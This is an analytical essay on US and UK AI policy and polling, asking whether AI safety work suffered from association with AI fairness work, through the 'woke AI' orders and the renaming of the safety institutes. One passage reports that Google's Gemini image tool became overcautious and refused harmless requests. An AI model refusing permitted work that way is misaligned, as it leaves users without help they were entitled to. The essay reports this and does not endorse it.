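Republicans respond strongly to the threat of enemies misusing AI. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI rules, surveyed 750 Republican voters on May 8–10. It found that 83% were very or somewhat concerned that "foreign adversaries, terrorists, criminals, or hostile governments" could exploit advanced AI to cause serious harm to Americans. A question that names four threatening groups will draw high levels of concern, but the result suggests that a safety funder can reach conservatives more easily by talking about terrorism and China than about AI escaping human control.

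Democrats and Republicans can differ more over AI safety policies than over the risks those policies address. In the Fox News poll, about 6 in 10 Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation, while about 6 in 10 Republicans wanted it to act independently. That implies a gap of roughly 20 points, larger than any in Voss's table. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (2026) describes a clear party difference when voters in its April survey weighed stricter rules against the risk of losing the lead in AI to China, though more Republicans still favored regulation than opposed it. A funder whose main goal is an international treaty would face a party split even if bias research did not exist.

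A treaty does not always divide the parties, however. In a University of Maryland survey, respondents weighed arguments for and against a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. Among Democrats, 77% supported it, as did 75% of Republicans. Because respondents had heard the opposing case, their agreement is more robust than most in this area. People may judge a ban on a particular weapon by what they think of the weapon, but "coordination" by what they think of foreign governments.

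Support for preventing catastrophe is broad in both parties but weak, and politicians can disappoint its supporters with little political risk. In YouGov's AI survey, 18% were very concerned that AI would end the human race, and 37% were very concerned that it would reinforce societal biases. Of the 15 outcomes other than extinction, bias had the smallest share of people very concerned, and misleading video and audio fakes had 63%. In the poll that Transformer cited, extinction ranked last in every demographic group.

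### The party gap since 2023

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats, but by June 2025 the two parties were about equally concerned. The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The results in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) imply that 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited in 2023. In a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults, the figures were 50% and 51%. Pew counts independents who lean toward a party as members of it.

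Later polls suggest that Democrats have become more worried about AI than Republicans. Fox News found in December 2025 that the share of voters who were extremely or very worried about AI had risen 7 points in two years. The share rose 10 points among Democrats and 13 among liberals. In a Harris poll reported by Axios (2026) in May, 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats.

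The trend on extinction is harder to establish because pollsters asked different questions. In August 2023, 78% of Republican and 75% of Democratic voters told YouGov that AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a radio station's summary. Democrats were ahead by 7 points in the Massachusetts poll and by 9 in YouGov's technology poll. The levels can't be compared, since it is much easier to agree that something could happen someday than that it will. But the order of the parties probably changed, as it did in Pew's series.

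Republican leaders' enthusiasm for AI is one likely cause. Axios suggests that President Trump's embrace of AI may be reassuring some Republicans. Young people lean Democratic and worry about entry-level jobs, which would widen the gap even if no one took cues from politicians. Neither explanation involves AI ethics, and safety funders gave little to bias research throughout the period in which the parties switched positions.

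Opinions of government regulation show the influence of party more clearly. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports Pew surveys from 2024, while Joe Biden was president, in which 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. In March 2025, two months into Trump's term, Pew asked 3,605 adults whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, and 38% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats expressed distrust. The second question also covered the European Union and China, so the comparison may explain part of the change. Still, a shift of about 30 points among Republicans in less than a year probably had much more to do with the new president than with any change in AI.

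This makes the largest gap in recent polls on regulation harder to interpret. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked a randomly recruited panel of adults whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI.

| Government has done | Democrats, Feb.–March | Republicans, Feb.–March | Democrats, June–July | Republicans, June–July |
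|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little | 77% | 53% | 80% | 58% |
| About the right amount | 13% | 38% | 12% | 31% |
| Too much | 9% | 7% | 8% | 9% |

Annenberg's gaps of 24 and then 22 points are much wider than the 9 points Pew found in 2024, when 64% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans worried that regulation would not go far enough. But Annenberg asked people to judge a government led by Trump, and Republicans who disagreed with Democrats mostly said it had done the right amount. Hardly anyone in either party thought it had done too much. The results are more encouraging for safety advocates than the size of the gap suggests, because 58% of Republicans said their own party's government had done too little.

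The gap also didn't grow between the two waves. Opposition to new data centers near people's homes rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans, so the parties moved in the same direction on one of the most heated AI issues of 2026. Whether the party gap has widened since 2023 depends on the question. The gap in general worry closed and then seems to have reopened with the parties reversed. The gap in views of the government's performance is wide, but it may change again with the next president.

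### Why politicians can divide when voters agree

Pollsters ask voters about one goal at a time, whereas legislators vote on bills that also have a sponsor, an enforcing agency and a cost. Two people who both want "rules for AI safety" may disagree about whether a federal agency should write them, whether states may add their own, and whether injured people may sue. Politicians have to settle these details, and the parties have disagreed for decades about federal agencies and lawsuits. The split over international coordination in the Fox News poll is a small example of the disagreement that appears when a question is about the means rather than the goal.

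Few voters choose a candidate because of AI. Navigator Research, a progressive polling group, found that few Americans considered it a top issue, although 60% wanted more regulation. A senator risks little by ignoring that majority, but may face a well-funded primary opponent after defying the president or a wealthy industry. As a result, a party's politicians can disagree with its voters for years.

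In 2026 there were some signs that Republican voters wanted more AI regulation than the White House did. *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026), a news story about a Politico survey, describes White House plans for an industry-friendly federal framework and Trump voters who remained skeptical of letting the industry develop without safeguards. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said Republican voters "are not buying this idea that no regulation is the optimal outcome". Among local officials, who are closer to their voters, Democrats have supported AI regulation more consistently, but Republicans moved toward majority support between 2022 and 2023.

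Neither party had won the public's trust on AI. Fox News (2026) asked 1,001 registered voters in April which party would handle AI better, and 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. When Navigator let people say neither or not sure, only 23% chose Democrats and 25% Republicans. An NBC News poll of 1,000 voters, taken from February 27 to March 3 and reported by The Washington Times (2026), also found little confidence in either party. The Annenberg Public Policy Center concluded that either party could gain by convincing the public that it had the right approach.

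The agreement among voters is real but may not last. Democrats and Republicans in Louisiana also agreed about school standards, as long as nobody named the standards. If Republican leaders all began to call safety rules a progressive project, many of their voters might follow. Those leaders were sending mixed signals in 2026. Trump promoted the industry, while his officials announced that he was considering safety tests for advanced models. Opinion can still be influenced, as those who want safety funders to keep their distance from ethics work argue, but that alone is no reason to think grants for bias research would influence it.

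### Experiments on messages and messengers

Polls taken once can't show whether mentioning bias costs safety any support. That takes a randomized experiment, and several come near the question.

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,142 Americans saw either positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic about that effect, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for companies that adopt AI. A short message on one subject can therefore change support for AI rules in general. But the experiment varied how harmful AI looked. A fairness message would also make AI look more harmful, which should increase support for regulation, while the partisan label that funders worry about would reduce it. Funders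 would need an experiment that separates these two effects to learn which is larger.

Better evidence that association with a party can change people's views comes from research on immigration. In a large survey in the week before the 2024 presidential election, researchers told some Americans that immigrants were likely to support Trump and other Republicans. Support for immigration fell among Democrats and rose among Republicans. Safety funders fear that associating AI safety with a party would shift support in the same way. But the researchers named a party and gave people a direct partisan interest in the policy. Telling people that a group also funds research on bias is a much weaker signal, and many might not recognize it as political.

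Some polls attach politicians' names to AI proposals without a comparison group. When ARI told 750 Republican voters that Trump was considering a plan for the government to test advanced AI for national security risks before its release, 77% supported it and 13% opposed it. The poll can't separate support for testing from support for Trump, because no respondents were given a version without his name.

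In the Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, voters agreed more strongly with statements by Pope Leo XIV and the Republican senator Josh Hawley than with one by the AI investor Marc Andreessen. The institute campaigns on family policy and favors holding AI companies liable for harm. A bigger limitation is that the three men said different things, so voters may have preferred the argument, the speaker or both. Testing the speaker's effect alone would have required attributing the same words to each man.

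None of these studies combined a message about catastrophe with one about bias. Fabrizio Gilardi and Emma Hoes tested whether stories about extinction distract people from present harms, but not whether messages about bias change how people respond to warnings about catastrophe.

Separate polls on safety tests and bias tests don't show how many people would support a bill that requires both. Suppose that 77% of Republicans favor safety tests, as in ARI's poll, and 62% favor tests for racial and gender bias, as in Voss's. If people back the bill only when they like both parts, Republican support could range from 39%, if the two groups overlap as little as possible (77 + 62 − 100), to 62%, if everyone who favors the bias tests also favors the safety tests. These limits are rough because the polls had different samples and wording, but they run from a clear minority to a comfortable majority,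 and a funder needs to know which to expect. A partisan label could push support below 39%, and people who care much more about one part than the other could lift it above 62%.

### An experiment that would test the strategy

The experiment would start with one safety bill, described to everyone in the same words. It could require the largest AI developers to test whether their models can help someone make a biological weapon or resist being shut down, and to report serious incidents to the government. Each participant would then read one of four versions:

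| Version | What it adds to the safety bill |
|---|---|
| Safety alone | Nothing |
| Joint bill | A section that requires tests for racial and gender bias |
| Bias funder | A sentence saying that the bill's main supporters also fund research on racial and gender bias |
| Neutral funder | A sentence saying that the same supporters also fund research on weather forecasting |

The experiment needs separate versions for the joint bill and the bias funder because they match different decisions. A campaigner who negotiates with progressive legislators may have to accept a fairness section in the bill. A foundation only has to decide whether to make grants for bias work, which leaves the bill unchanged. The neutral version helps rule out a simpler explanation, that people distrust any supporter with a second cause. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* raises this worry about hobby politics.

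Half of the people in each group should also read an attack from a Republican senator who calls the bill "woke AI". Without the attack, the experiment would measure only how voters react to the association on their own, and much of the fear is about how opponents could use it. The same senator should make the attack in all four versions. If the attack lowers support for the safety bill alone as much as for the version with a bias funder, avoiding bias research offers no protection against it.

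The experiment would mainly measure whether participants want their own member of Congress to vote for the bill. Those who read the joint version should also rate its safety section separately, because otherwise dislike of the bias tests would look like lost support for safety. Participants could also guess which party the bill's supporters probably belong to. If the bias sentence changes their guesses but not their support for the bill, the party label spreads to the bill but does little harm.

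The sample has to be large. If 70% of Republicans support the safety bill alone, the researchers would need about 1,370 Republicans per version for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 65%, or about 350 for a fall to 60%. Detecting the five-point fall with four versions would therefore take about 5,500 Republicans, and as many Democrats, since a gain among Democrats might offset a loss among Republicans. Testing whether the attack makes the bias sentence more damaging would take roughly four times as many people for an effect of the same size.

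Money is not a serious obstacle. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch paid American participants £0.75 each for a five-minute survey. At that rate, 11,000 people would cost a little over £8,000 before platform fees. A nationally representative sample would cost considerably more, and finding enough Republicans on one platform could be difficult. But even a bill many times larger would be small for the main safety funders.

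A funder would have to scale down any loss of support found in the experiment, because few voters would ever hear of the grants. If the sentence cut Republican support by 10 points but only one Republican in twenty heard of the grants, total Republican support would fall by half a point. Legislators and their staff are much more likely to find out who pays for a campaign, so a funder might learn more from a smaller experiment on congressional staff than from the one on voters.

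## What governments removed and what they kept, 2023 to 2026

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that covered both AI safety and discrimination by AI. An executive order instructs federal agencies, and a later president can cancel it without Congress. Donald Trump canceled this one on his first day back in office. His administration then had to decide what to do with the programs that had grown out of it. Those decisions are the closest thing to a test of whether combining safety work with fairness work endangers the safety work.

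### What the Biden order joined

The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) lists eight principles. The first is that AI must be safe and secure, and the fourth is that AI policy must be consistent with "advancing equity and civil rights". The order gives detailed instructions on the two subjects in separate sections.

The safety section required the Department of Commerce to collect reports from developers of the most powerful models, initially those trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws. Until the government issued guidance on these tests, companies had to report what they had found about biological weapons, software vulnerabilities,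 influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. Biden's definition of a dangerous model also covered one that could escape human control through deception.

The equity section relied mostly on existing law. It directed the attorney general to coordinate civil-rights enforcement in cases involving AI, the Department of Labor to advise federal contractors on discrimination in AI hiring, and the housing department to issue guidance on software that screens tenants. By July 2024, the order had led to a final rule applying nondiscrimination requirements to AI in health programs, according to Defense One (2024).

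The two subjects overlap in the definition of red-teaming, which gives "harmful or discriminatory outputs" as an example of the flaws testers look for. But discrimination wasn't one of the four subjects companies first had to report on. A president who objected only to the equity section could have deleted it and left the safety reports almost unchanged.

AI safety and AI ethics were harder to separate in the institutions that followed. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards, housed a new AI Safety Institute. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023) announced a group of outside organizations to work with the institute. In the call for members, as the American Economic Association reproduced it, NIST asked for expertise in "AI Safety", "Responsible AI" and "AI Fairness", among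 other subjects. More than 280 organizations eventually took part.

### The Gemini pictures

In December 2023, about a month after Biden signed the order, Trump promised to cancel it. The Washington Times (2024) quotes him telling a rally in Iowa that he would also "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens". His complaint was about censorship, and he made it before conservatives had their best-known example of what they disliked.

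In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot began to generate pictures of people. Users who asked for historical figures got people of the wrong race. Axios reported in *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* (2024) that Elon Musk called the errors "racist and anti-civilizational", that the New York Post and others called Google "woke", and that the criticism came particularly from the right. Google stopped the tool from depicting people about three weeks after the launch (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch*).

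The next day, Prabhakar Raghavan, a Google senior vice president, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that Google had adjusted the tool to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, and someone who asks for a picture of football players may not want them all to be one ethnicity. The adjustment didn't account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

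Conservatives had complained about political bias in chatbots before, but whether a written answer leaned left was debatable. The inaccurate pictures of historical figures gave them an example of "woke AI" that anyone could recognize at a glance and share without explanation. The critics were also right about part of the cause, since Google had deliberately adjusted the tool toward diversity. Nobody seems to have measured how much the pictures helped spread the phrase, but the first example in Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI" is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures.

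The unnecessary refusals may have hurt safety's reputation as much. Companies often call limits on a chatbot's output safety measures, and Raghavan wrote that Google had also tuned the tool to avoid violent and sexually explicit images. A conservative who followed the story could easily have concluded that "AI safety" meant a chatbot that refuses to answer and lectures its users, which is the kind of confusion Winga complains about. A fairness researcher who tested historical requests before the launch might have caught the errors that led to it.

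### Repeal

In July 2024, the Republican Party (2024) promised in its platform to repeal Biden's order, saying that it "hinders AI Innovation" and "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. The party promised AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" instead. The platform doesn't mention the safety reports, biological weapons or loss of control, so it's unclear whether the party objected to those parts of the order or hadn't thought about them.

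Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, explained the platform differently. In a statement quoted in *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order*, he called it an unsurprising response to Biden claiming so much authority over AI without Congress. He said this had politicized the issue and ended growing bipartisan momentum for a law. If he is right, an order limited to safety would have provoked much the same reaction, because the reporting duty was one of the boldest uses of presidential power in Biden's order. Biden based that duty on the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents authority over industry for national defense.

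Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) cancels 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, and the AI order is 59th on the list. The opening paragraph of Trump's order attacks diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), open borders and "climate extremism", but gives no reason specific to AI. Several of the canceled orders were about racial equity, including one from February 2023 that Biden's AI order cited as a foundation for its own equity policy.

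The list of orders Trump canceled includes the AI order, along with orders on who takes charge of the Department of Agriculture if its leaders are absent, on ethics commitments for officials, and on a commission to study the Supreme Court. Because the list is so broad, the AI order's place on it is weak evidence that Trump canceled it because of DEI.

His reasons became clearer three days later, when he signed a new order calling for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" (Federal Register, 2025). He also told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy, which was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". A safety rule that slowed American companies could therefore fail the review even if it had nothing to do with race or gender.

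The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), focuses mostly on business. It criticizes "onerous and unnecessary government control" and requirements that it says would stifle private innovation, and has one sentence on ideological bias. Fortune (2025) connected the new order with Musk's warnings about "woke AI", so observers at the time saw both business and ideological concerns in the order.

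At least one supporter of the repeal blamed safety advocates for the order. Bob Gourley, a former chief technology officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, celebrated the end of an order that "AI doomers & decels" (people who want to slow AI down) had worked to get, according to The Washington Times (2025). Gourley was one person posting online, but he objected to caution about AI, which safety funders can't give up.

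The law firm Ogletree noted in early 2025 that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against workplace discrimination, had also removed its AI guidance from its website. The removal didn't change the laws, but employers lost an official explanation of how those laws apply to AI.

### Britain's institute

Britain openly separated bias from safety. On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in a Labour government, renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK Government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would study how people could use AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It also gained a criminal misuse team,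 shared with the Home Office.

Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If both were right, the institute had little bias research to lose, and the announcement mostly clarified what it would not take up. Critics took it more seriously, including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society. He was among those who objected in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

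The government still cited the risk that most worries safety funders when it made its case for the institute. In a statement to Parliament on February 24, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), it warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and said the institute would be critical to dealing with this. In a letter to a parliamentary committee the same day, Kyle (2025) said the name reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications.

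Britain's reasons for the change are uncertain. Days before it, the American vice president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. Britain, like the United States, refused to sign the summit's declaration. Fortune (2025) noted that Kyle's words closely resembled calls at the time to be less afraid of risk, and Kyle emphasized economic growth. He may have wanted to please the American government, attract AI companies, or give a young institute a clearer job. Any of these reasons could hold even if bias research had not lost the institute any support.

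### America's institute

The American institute had never worked mainly on fairness either. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, agreed in an interview for CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* that it concentrated on the most advanced AI. In August 2024 the institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to NIST (2024). If conservatives had objected only to work on race and gender, it should have been fairly safe.

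Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported in February 2025 that the administration was targeting the US AI Safety Institute in its mass firings of recently hired staff. Most of the institute's employees fell into that group because the institute was new. The firings were government-wide, so they aren't evidence of particular hostility to AI safety, but the institute's staff also weren't invited to the Paris summit. However, Fortune (2025) noted that Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, had spoken highly of NIST and its AI work at his confirmation hearing a few weeks earlier.

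The evidence that best fits the fear of guilt by association came in March, when NIST sent the consortium's members a new research agreement. According to Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*, NIST told scientists who worked with the institute to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. The earlier agreement had encouraged technical work on models that discriminate by gender, race, age or economic inequality. This is a trade publication's account, not the agreement itself, but it is plausible. The consortium's 2023 call for members had included all three terms, and Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, reported in April that Trump's directive on "ideological bias" had begun to reach NIST's scientists and their partners.

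Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on June 3. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security. But he kept the voluntary evaluations of companies' AI systems for capabilities that could threaten national security.

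| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| New name | AI Security Institute, February 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, June 2025 |
| What officials dropped | "Safety" in the name; any focus on bias or freedom of speech | "Safety" in the name; reportedly "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" in partners' objectives |
| Testing they kept | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks |
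| Work they emphasized | Fraud, child sexual abuse and other criminal misuse | Rivals' AI systems, including hidden "backdoors" and foreign influence |
| Loss of human control | Government warned of risks "from the models themselves" | Not among the examples of "demonstrable risks" |

The last row matters to anyone who cares mainly about systems that resist control. Biden's order included that danger in its definition of the most powerful models. Lutnick's statement mentions covert, malicious behavior only in connection with adversaries' systems. The American center may still have tested American models for such behavior, since the statement only gives examples.

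Safety advocates could still be relieved. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation described the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission, which he said reflected support from lawmakers of both parties, industry groups and the public. His organization wanted the center to survive, so it had reason to welcome the new name, but the list of tests partly supports his reading.

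### The consortium in 2026

By March 2026 the center's priorities sounded more commercial. A NIST presentation (2026) listed adoption of American AI at home and abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection of American AI from adversaries, and only the last two resemble safety work.

In May, NIST also removed "Safety" from the name of the consortium and gave it six working groups. One of them restarts earlier work on chemical and biological security, which had evidently stopped. In its *AI Consortium FAQs*, published in July, NIST wrote that much of the consortium's previous work would continue and that it expected activities to resume in earnest in August. The interruption set back safety work, whatever caused it. The new agreement restricts members to one approved statement about their participation, so outsiders may learn less about the work than before.

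Another working group, which has "Bias Effects" in its name, works with a US intelligence research agency so that intelligence analysts can use language models with confidence. Their work covers misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack. A project on systematic errors might fit, but one on racial disparities in lending probably would not. The government was willing to study bias when it presented bias as a reliability problem for its own analysts.

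Soon after dropping the word "safety", NIST invited new members to help build "a measurement science for super intelligence". Safety funders once worried that they would lose researchers' respect by using a term like "super intelligence".

### What the federal rules on "woke AI" require

On July 23, 2025, Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in the federal government and told an audience in Washington that Americans don't want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. According to Michigan Public (2025), the order bars agencies from contracting with companies whose chatbots display partisan bias, and lists DEI and critical race theory as examples of that bias.

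The order sets two principles for the language models that agencies buy. The first is truth-seeking, which includes accuracy about history and honesty about uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, which bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order doesn't forbid research on discrimination or regulate what companies sell to private customers.

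The Office of Management and Budget, which sets rules for federal agencies, issued the detailed purchasing instructions on December 11, 2025. Agencies must write the two principles into contracts for language models, get basic documentation from the seller, and give users a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their procedures. A seller that breaks the terms can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its system.

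An agency can't tell whether a chatbot is neutral without testing it. It might ask the same question in the voice of a conservative and then a progressive, and compare the answers. Fairness researchers already run this kind of test for race and gender. The order therefore creates some demand for their methods, though the concern is bias against different groups.

The administration published its AI Action Plan on the same day as the July order. Brookings' *Trump’s executive orders politicize AI* reports that the plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The plan also recommended research on AI interpretability, control and robustness, and it gave the renamed center the job of evaluating the most advanced models for national-security risks. Safety funders pay for work on these subjects.

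### The passage on Colorado

In December 2025 Trump also signed an order against state AI laws. The order created a Department of Justice task force to challenge these laws in court and required the Department of Commerce to list the ones it considers onerous. States on the list could lose some broadband money. Trump also asked officials to draft a federal law that would override state rules, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety, data centers and states' own use of AI, but not for catastrophic risk.

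The order claims that states increasingly require companies to build ideological bias into their models. Its example is a 2024 Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination" in important decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. According to the order, the law might force a model to give false results to avoid treating or affecting protected groups differently. Colorado had already postponed the start of the law from February to June 2026.

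In a hypothetical case, a lender's model correctly predicts that 10% of applicants from one group and 20% from another will fail to repay. If the lender rejects everyone above a fixed level of risk, it will probably reject more of the second group. It could even out the results by understating that group's risk, which would be the falsehood the order describes. It could instead look for information that better identifies reliable borrowers in both groups, which would make the model fairer and more accurate. The Colorado law, as passed in 2024, required reasonable care to protect people from unlawful discrimination and did not require companies to falsify predictions.

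This passage is the closest these documents come to the danger that safety funders fear, because a fairness law served as an argument for an order that also threatens safety laws. California's SB 53, which Berger and Oehlsen praised, requires large developers to publish their safety practices. The December order calls for a federal agency to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state standards.

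However, Colorado's legislators did not need a grant from a safety foundation to pass their law, and Trump could have cited it regardless of what those foundations funded. In his order, he also complains that companies face fifty different sets of rules, an objection that applies equally to a state law about biological weapons. Most of the order's argument does not depend on the Colorado passage.

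### Association, separation or dislike of regulation

These decisions fit three explanations to different degrees. Officials may have cut fairness work because they could do so without affecting safety work. Safety work may have suffered because people associated it with fairness. Or both may have lost support because the administration disliked restrictions on companies.

Dislike of regulation best explains why the safety reports ended. They were compulsory, whereas the tests that survived were voluntary. The fact sheet emphasized burdens on business, and Vance mocked caution about safety in his Paris speech, although he also complained about image generators that showed George Washington as Black. Officials later attacked safety groups and Anthropic directly. Grants for bias research are unlikely to explain those attacks, because there were hardly any.

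Dislike of regulation doesn't fully explain the administration's choices. It wanted references to DEI deleted from NIST's risk guide, which was voluntary, but it kept voluntary tests for biological weapons and cyberattacks. This suggests that officials objected to fairness itself. People who want safety funders to avoid AI ethics work are right that fairness had become a liability with this administration.

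The United States kept its tests for weapons and cyberattacks, although the same president had promoted both fairness and safety in one order and the same consortium had worked on both. Britain also dropped bias but kept its security tests. If association with fairness had done lasting damage, the safety work should have been harder to keep, so it doesn't follow from the cuts that fairness had endangered safety.

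Most of the evidence that AI safety was harmed by its association with AI ethics is about wording. American officials reportedly removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from partners' objectives in the same instruction, and Lutnick complained of "censorship", which fits chatbots' answers better than tests for biological weapons. Some officials may have seen safety and fairness as one project, disliked the whole vocabulary of the Biden years, or taken "safety" to mean delay, as Vance apparently did. Losing its name can hurt a new institute that needs staff and allies, but less than losing its testing would.

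A fairer test would compare two orders signed by the same Democratic president, one on safety alone and one on safety and ethics. If Trump had repealed only the joint order, the case for keeping the two subjects apart would be strong. Given the complaints about business and presidential power, he would probably have repealed both. The reporting duty might have had a better chance of surviving in a law passed by Congress, because a president can't repeal a law alone.

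### Events that came after the choices

Most of these events came too late to explain why safety funders gave so little to bias research. Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in 2015 and 2016, and the research agendas of 2016 and 2021 left fairness outside their scope. Trump's promise to cancel Biden's order came in December 2023, the Gemini pictures in February 2024, and the "woke AI" order in July 2025.

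A funder could have foreseen the conflict and acted early, because people who followed American politics in 2016 had reason to expect race and gender to divide the parties, whatever the technology. But Karnofsky discussed the risks of funding AI at length that year without mentioning political parties, so the later events are weak evidence of what he and his colleagues had in mind.

These events could still have influenced more recent choices. Berger and Oehlsen stated Coefficient's bipartisan principle in 2025, the year Biden's order was revoked, and a grantmaker who read about the new NIST agreements that spring would have had a new reason to avoid the word "fairness". But the Survival and Flourishing Fund had access to the same news and still kept its Fairness track open in 2026.

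## Whether distance brought support from both parties

AI safety funders had paid for very little research on bias when advisers to President Trump began attacking the AI safety field in October 2025. The attacks were fierce and openly political, which suggests that keeping a distance from AI ethics did not protect safety work from a partisan label. Votes on AI bills are more encouraging for safety advocates, because Republican legislators often supported measures that White House officials disliked.

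### A safety law called "woke AI"

The quarrel began when Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, published a talk in which he called AI "a real and mysterious creature" and urged companies to listen to the public's fears. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, replied on October 14 by accusing Anthropic of using fear to get rules that suited it, according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025).

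Within a week Sacks went further and wrote that the real issue was Anthropic's agenda "to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states like California". 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* connects the remark with Anthropic's support for SB 53, the California law on safety practices, and its opposition to a ten-year ban on state AI regulation proposed in Congress.

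SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and has no rules on racial or gender bias, so Sacks was calling a law about catastrophic risk "woke". He may also have had in mind Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. In that case, he was treating safety and fairness as one project, which is what people who favor distance from AI ethics fear. But the two laws had state regulation in common, and a funder that wants state safety laws can't remove that link by declining to fund bias research.

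Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, attacked the wider movement. Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that he described effective altruists and the AI safety lobby as traditional allies of the left who were angry about losing influence. He also accused safety groups of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California. Krishnan placed the whole movement on one side of politics, but his reported complaints were about its allies and the laws he said it was pushing.

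Brendan Steinhauser, a former organizer in the conservative Tea Party movement who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, had a different explanation. He told TechCrunch, in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, that Sacks was worried because the safety movement was growing and people wanted to hold AI companies accountable. Steinhauser has an interest in believing this. If he is right, safety groups will be attacked this way whenever they start to succeed, whatever else their donors fund.

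### How Anthropic answered

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on October 21 in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He listed Anthropic's $200 million agreement with the Department of War, its praise for Trump's AI Action Plan, its employees from both parties, and its advisers who had been senior officials under Trump. He added that SB 53 posed little threat to startups because it exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue.

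Amodei answered the charge of political bias by citing research on bias. A study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, had found Anthropic's main model less politically slanted than most of its major rivals, and he also cited a Stanford study of users' perceptions. Without such measurements he could only have denied the charge. These studies were about politics rather than race or gender, but the methods overlap, and a safety organization that avoided the subject of bias entirely would have less evidence to offer when someone called it woke.

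The reply didn't settle the matter. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) described Amodei's December meetings with Trump officials and senators from both parties as an effort to repair relations. Less than three months later, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

Anthropic had given the president more personal reasons to dislike it. Nolan notes that Amodei once likened Trump to a "feudal warlord". Reid Hoffman, a major Democratic donor whose firm had invested in Anthropic, publicly defended the company, and Sacks responded by attacking Hoffman's politics. Sacks denied that he was targeting Anthropic and said it had presented itself as an enemy of the administration.

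### Sacks's charge against the donors

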